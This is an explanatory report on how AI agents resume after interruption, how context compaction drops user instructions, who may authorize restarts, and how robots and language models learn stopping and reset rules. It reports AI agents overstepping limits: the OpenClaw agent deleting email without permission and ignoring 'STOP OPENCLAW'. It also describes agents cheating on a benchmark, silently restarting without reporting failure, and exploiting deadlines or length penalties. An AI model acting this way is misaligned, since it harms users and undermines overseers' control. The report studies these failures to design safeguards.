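Those scores follow from the design, since a method that always picks the latest checkpoint has to fail when the latest is always wrong. All 40 documents still passed their final check because a model repaired each one after the restart, so testing only the finished documents would have missed the 20 bad starting points. A bad start can matter even when the document passes, because the final check tested only for an exact item, such as a citation or a heading, and would have missed any other flaw carried over from the rejected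 version. With payments, a bad start can also do damage before any final check takes place.

Another test measured how much work a checkpoint saves. Starting over after a failure at step 2, 4 or 8 took 2, 4 or 8 extra actions respectively, while restoring a checkpoint took one each time. Both ways of choosing the checkpoint did equally well here because the latest checkpoint was always sound.

The last test covered permission. In each of six groups, one case required the system to continue, one had expired evidence, and one had an earlier action with an unknown outcome. The system was correct in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and holding back in 24. Zhang and Liu supplied all the rules and facts, so the perfect score shows that the program followed its rules but not whether those rules would suit a real company.

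### The instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had started deleting her email without permission. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, she wrote that she had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction.

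Yue's screenshots show that she told the agent at 6:01 p.m. not to continue and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, and one of its comments read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the case more cautiously, saying that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails.

Compaction is Yue's own explanation, and it may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but thought she might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent didn't follow the new ones. It may not have received them until it finished the commands it was running, or it may have read them and carried on.

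Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They had an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b suggest deletions from an inbox, with the same condition that it wait for permission. After compaction, they sent a scripted message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 of them afterwards.

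The condition survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the condition, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. When the researchers repeated the condition in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. Keeping the condition in the agent's context therefore helps but isn't enough, and a harness should also block the delete tool until the user gives permission.

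How often summaries lose instructions depends heavily on the setting. When Wang and colleagues placed single instructions in long records, the summaries kept 17% of them on average, but most of the models were small or open-weight. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that 81% of 269 instructions from real coding sessions survived the next summary. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, but about 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

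Losses also accumulate, because each summary draws on the one before. On a programming benchmark whose instructions included three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, although the harness explicitly required summaries to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. In these runs the cheating began before the first summary, so the missing rules didn't cause it.

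### What has to survive word for word

Salle and colleagues suggest that a summary can safely omit whatever the agent can look up again, such as the contents of its files, but a user's instruction often exists only in the conversation. The table lists four items that the harness should store exactly, outside the summary, with an example of what a summary might do to each.

| Item | Exact record | Possible summary |
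|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Pay the 40 approved invoices by Friday" | Pay the remaining invoices |
| Prohibition | "Don't pay into a new account until I confirm it" | Be careful with new accounts |
| Approval | Invoice 34, $1,200, account ending 4417, valid until Friday at 5 p.m. | Invoice 34 is approved |
| Work done | Invoice 30, accepted by the bank on Thursday at 3:12 p.m., with its reference number | About 30 invoices paid |

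An agent that resumes from the right-hand column would not know that it had missed a deadline or that an approval had expired. Wang and colleagues tested a simple remedy, in which a small model copies each user instruction into a separate list and the harness attaches the list to every summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends a similar lasting record of requirements, document versions, pending approvals and completed actions.

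The harness also has to make sure the agent receives the record. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on research projects that run for 12 to 24 hours, found that OpenAI's Codex sometimes started a new conversation after repeated errors without reporting a failure. The agent then continued without its earlier context. A harness can catch this by comparing the conversation's identifier before and after a restart.

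### When an approval expires

An approval covers a particular payment to a particular account. If the supplier for invoice 34 changes banks, the manager's approval no longer applies, even if it hasn't expired.

The right expiry date depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the chance that the manager would no longer approve an invoice rises by 1 in 3,000 each day, asking again takes $2 of the manager's time, and the company can't recover a wrong payment. For a $1,200 invoice, the expected loss from relying on the old approval grows by 40 cents a day and reaches $2 after five days, so it is worth asking again then. For a $30 invoice, the loss grows by a cent a day, so the approval could last 200 days.

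An expiry date doesn't help if the manager withdraws an approval before that date. Thursday's checkpoint still contains the approval that the manager withdrew over the weekend. The agent therefore has to look up each approval in the system where the manager grants and withdraws approvals, not in its own notes.

### Who may authorize a restart?

How a task resumes should depend on why it stopped. After a crash, the harness can restart the agent automatically a limited number of times, since nobody decided to end the work. If the budget ran out, the person who controls the money has to approve the restart. If the finance manager ordered the stop, only that manager or someone with at least the same authority should lift it. If the agent was under suspicion, somebody should find out what went wrong before the task resumes.

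Whoever authorizes the restart needs to know what the agent will do next. Zhang and Liu leave human authorization to future work, but they suggest showing the reviewer a specific starting point and action instead of asking for general permission to continue. The inbox experiment supports this, because the agent deleted email after messages that said little more than "continue". On Monday, "Pay eight invoices, $9,600 in total, to accounts that haven't changed" would be a better request than "Resume the task?"

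The agent shouldn't control the rules for its own restart. In one of Zhang and Liu's tests, a tampered program widened the list of permitted actions. A checker that got its rules from that program accepted the run, while one that used a copy saved beforehand rejected it, though only after the forbidden action had taken effect.

A frozen agent may also resume after its replacement has started. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that discards anything the old version of a run still produces. Discarding output doesn't reverse a payment, so the bank or the harness would have to refuse the old agent's payments, much as numbered locks block its changes to a record.

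### The cost of rechecking everything

A restarted agent could recheck every fact it relied on, but that can cost as much as the task. Suppose each invoice depends on five facts: the amount billed, the amount ordered, whether the order still stands, the approval and the bank details. At 10 cents a check, rechecking all 40 invoices would cost $20, the entire original budget.

Most of those checks are unnecessary. A single look at the bank's list confirms the 30 payments already made. For each of the other ten invoices, the two amounts come from documents that don't change, so only 30 checks remain, at a cost of $3. The kernels help to choose these checks by showing which facts the remaining steps need.

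A failed check doesn't always call for a new plan, because the obstacle may clear in time. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that a driver won't reach for several hours.

A manager can also withdraw an approval between the check and the payment. If the agent checks all ten approvals at nine and sends the last payment at four, the manager could withdraw the last approval during those seven hours without the agent noticing. Checking each approval just before its payment shortens the gap to seconds. The payment system can remove the gap if it accepts an instruction such as "pay only if this approval is still valid" and checks and pays in a single operation. If the manager changes their mind after the payment, they can only ask the supplier for the money back.

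## Can a system learn to stop and to reset itself?

People wrote nearly all the stopping and reset rules described so far, but a system can also learn such rules by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behavior to collect more reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training usually runs in episodes, each ending with a reset to a standard starting state so that the program can try again. Software can reset a simulation automatically, but with a real robot somebody has to reset the scene by hand, for example by putting a cup back on a table, perhaps thousands of times.

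### Endings and cut-offs

An episode may end because a walking robot falls over, or because the time limit runs out while it is still walking. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that a program can learn badly if it treats the two endings alike.

Many learning methods estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the program can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.99. If the robot never falls, the value of its current state is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

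After each step, the program moves its estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ · v(s′)

Here r is the reward the system has just received and v(s′) is its current estimate for the next state. No more reward follows a fall, so the target is r alone. If the software treats the time limit like a fall, the last step before the cut-off appears to be worth only 1. Keeping the second term whenever only the time limit ended the episode corrects this, giving 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

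The mistake also affects earlier steps, because the robot cannot observe the time and its posture looks the same throughout. With a limit of 300 steps, the estimate v for that posture settles at about 75, the solution of v = 1 + 0.99 × (299/300) × v. With a limit of 50 steps, it settles at about 34. In a test with a simulated one-legged robot, the corrected program trained in episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

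When a task really ends at a deadline, the program needs to know how much time is left. When given this information, the one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance. It faced no penalty for falling over afterwards, just as the broom with a 1 p.m. goal faces none for leaving the tap running.

A visible deadline can also make a program take more risks. In another of these tests, the program drives a car in a slow queue towards an exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward, while overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so and a 10% chance of causing a crash. Waiting is better when there is plenty of time, but overtaking is better with one place to go and one move left. The program that was shown the time left learned to switch from waiting to overtaking as time ran out. The only penalty for a crash was losing the chance to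 reach the exit, so developers who show an agent its deadline should use a reward that also accounts for the harm from a rushed step.

### Stopping as part of a skill

A robot also has to learn when to end each part of its work. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a skill that lasts several steps. An option consists of the states in which it may start, a policy, and a termination function β, where β(s) is the probability that the skill stops in state s.

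In Sutton and colleagues' example of a robot docking with its charger, β is 1 once the robot has docked. It is also 1 when the charger is out of sight, because the policy works only while the robot can see the charger. The same function therefore covers both success and giving up. If β depends only on the current state, it can't include a timeout, so they also allow it to depend on everything that has happened since the skill began.

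A designer can write β by hand, or the program can revise it from experience. The program can also interrupt a skill when it estimates that a different one has a higher value. Sutton and colleagues show that this can work better than letting every skill run to its planned end.

### Learning to undo the task

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained a second policy to return the robot to its starting state, alongside the "forward" policy that attempts the task. The two work together like this:

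1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function estimates how well the robot could get back to the start after that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the estimate is the probability of getting back.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the software blocks the action and lets the reset policy take over. This is an "early abort".
4. Otherwise the robot acts, and when the attempt ends, the reset policy tries to return it to the start.
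5. If the reset policy fails a set number of times, a person has to do a "hard" reset.

A single bad estimate could let a dangerous action through, so most of the experiments used 20 value functions and blocked an action if any of them fell below the threshold.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated task of pushing a puck to a target, the program needed half as many hard resets as one that had a hard reset after every episode. It learned somewhat more slowly but eventually earned as much reward. A simulated robot running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as usual and earned more reward, probably because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

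The reset policy also lets the forward policy keep practicing. In one task, the program must swing a ball on a string into a cup. Without resets, a program that catches the ball once can earn the maximum reward by holding it there, so it never learns to catch it from below. With a reset policy that drops the ball again, the program learned the task.

All of these tests were simulations, and the method can predict failures only after some have occurred. It also counts every hard reset as equally bad, although breaking a glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

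A more basic limit is that the robot must be able to return from at least one state in which it has succeeded. The invoice agent can't do this, because no policy can reliably get a supplier to return the money. An early-abort rule would therefore block every payment. Learned resets are better suited to practice, where the result doesn't have to last, than to tasks meant to have an external effect.

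### Learning with very few resets

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces EARL, a benchmark that measures how well programs learn when resets are rare. Ordinary training resets the scene every 100 to 1,000 steps, but EARL resets it only every 100,000 to 400,000. The table gives final scores on three simulated tasks, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | Rare resets, forward policy only | Rare resets, forward and reset policies | Frequent resets |
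|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Closing a door | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A reset policy was enough for the mug and the door but didn't help with the peg, which tended to get stuck around the box it was meant to go into. A later method, from *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024), matched or beat training with frequent resets on both the door and the peg.

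Learning with rare resets can also produce a more robust policy. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while the one trained with a reset policy lost 14.3%. The second policy had already practiced from more starting points because its scene was rarely reset during training.

Recent robots start from large models that have learned from many human demonstrations, but these models struggle without resets too. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained two such models in simulation to put objects on plates and other receptacles. Both had a success rate of 65% with a reset every 80 steps, but their rates fell to 0% and 2% with a reset every 2,560 steps. Objects gradually scattered or fell off the table, and the arm began each task in an unfamiliar position. Returning the arm to its usual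 position, which requires no human help, raised one model's success rate by 10 to 25 percentage points.

In these tests, a learned reset did no better than waiting for the next scheduled one. Putting objects back is about as hard to learn as the task itself, and a robot that is still learning to do it can knock more of them off the table. The biggest improvement came from a simple program that checked for objects that had fallen or gone out of reach and triggered a reset if it found any. It raised success from 14% to 64%, and it still did best when every method was allowed 1,000 resets. But it read the objects' exact positions from the simulator, and a real robot would have to work these out from its cameras.

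### What real robots have achieved

A robot can avoid many resets by choosing a next task that suits the scene its last attempt left behind. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a real robot arm eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, a model lists the tasks that are possible in the current scene and gives more weight to those the robot has recently failed more often. If the robot closes the drawer 90% of the time and hangs up a mug 40% of the time, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practices with the mug six times as often when both tasks are possible.

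Average success rose from 55% to 71.9% over five runs. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and people had to intervene 30 times, usually because it had dropped an object in an awkward position. This approach works only if each attempt ends in a state from which the robot can practice another task.

Another approach is to write the reset beforehand. In *ENPIRE* by Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), coding agents wrote programs to reset the scene and check for success, with people correcting them during setup. The agents then improved the robots' policies without human help, and the robots succeeded in 99% of attempts at tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. An attempt could include up to eight retries, so 99% is not the first-try success rate.

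The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a reset program takes few resources to run but handles only the situations its author expected. It also warns that if nobody notices a failed reset, the next trial starts from the wrong state and its result goes into the training data under the wrong label. A reset therefore needs a verifier, just as a task does.

The learned recovery policy in *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did better than the learned resets in CRONOS. It learned first from successful recoveries in a simulated copy of the workstation, then from human demonstrations and its own successes on real robots. This may explain the difference, because the robot in CRONOS had to discover its resets by trial and error. In *Recova*, a separate model monitors the robot, calls the recovery policy when something goes wrong and checks the scene afterwards. Objects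 don't have to be back where they started, as long as the robot can continue.

Across four real tasks, several rounds of training raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%. The recovery skills raised it further to 87.5%. On one task, the rate of human intervention fell from 87.5% to 0% over four rounds. If the robot needs help twice in a row, a person carries out the whole next attempt, which prevents an endless cycle of failure and recovery.

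### Teaching language models when to stop

When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, an episode normally ends when the model writes a marker that closes its response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the model therefore controls the length of its own episodes. Long responses use more compute and give errors time to build up. ThinkPrune, one method the survey describes, gives no reward for any response that exceeds a length limit, then lowers the limit in later rounds. It deliberately treats a cut-off as a true ending because the aim is to make the model finish sooner.

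A model can learn to stop without learning whether it has the right answer. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes training models to give accurate probabilities, with a penalty for long reasoning. When random noise replaced the reward for accuracy, the penalty still made almost every response finish. Without the penalty, responses were longer and more of them failed to finish.

A length penalty can also teach an agent to skip checks that are worth making. Suppose training gives the invoice agent 1 point for each correct decision and subtracts 0.02 points for each check, including its 10-cent check for canceled orders. If one order in 1,000 is canceled, that check raises the chance of a correct decision by only 0.001, so the agent learns to skip it. If the penalty matched the check's real cost, 10 cents on an average invoice of $1,200, it would be about 0.00008 points, and the agent would learn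 to check.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, note that models trained under strict length limits adapt poorly to unfamiliar tasks. They instead train a model to recognize when it has enough information. In their medical test, the model reads a conversation with a simulated patient and decides whether to ask another question or stop, and a separate model then makes the diagnosis. The training examples come in pairs:

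1. The researchers find a point where one answer from the patient raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50%. They label this conversation "stop".
2. They replace only the last question and answer, so that the chance falls below 30%. They label this version "continue".
3. Another language model writes a reason for each label, and the model learns to give both the reason and the decision.

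Because the two conversations are equally long and nearly identical, the model can't learn a shortcut such as always stopping after six questions. The pairs resemble those in AgentAbstain, but here they serve as both training and test data.

The model is trained to maximize its chance of success, multiplied by γ for each extra question. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the chance of a correct diagnosis is 60% now, 80% after one more question and 85% after two. The scores are 0.60 for stopping now, 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 for one more question and 0.81 × 0.85 ≈ 0.69 for two, so the model should ask one more question and then stop. Liu, Qu and colleagues report that the method is more efficient and produces more correct answers than other fine-tuning methods, in both diagnosis and mathematics. It needs many past cases with known answers, which are easier to collect for exam questions than for a company's unusual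 invoices.

Developers can also train the stopping decision separately. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) leaves the reasoning model unchanged and adds a small "stop head" that decides at regular checkpoints whether the agent has reasoned enough to act. Like β in a robot's skill, the head gives a probability of stopping. If that probability is 0.2 at every checkpoint, the chance of stopping at the third is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. The head learns to balance the length of the reasoning against agreement with a reference action. If the reference action is wrong, training can reward the head for stopping early when the agent chooses the same wrong action.

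These methods train a model to stop reasoning or asking questions, a narrower decision than when to end a long task with several agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveyed systems in which one model, the orchestrator, directs others, and found none that directly trained the orchestrator to decide when to stop. The runs ended after a fixed number of steps or when something outside the orchestrator, such as a program with the correct answer, signaled completion.

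The survey suggests rewarding an orchestrator for weighing the expected gain from another step against the resources that step would use. A separate verifier would have to measure that gain, or training would teach the orchestrator to report progress it hadn't made.
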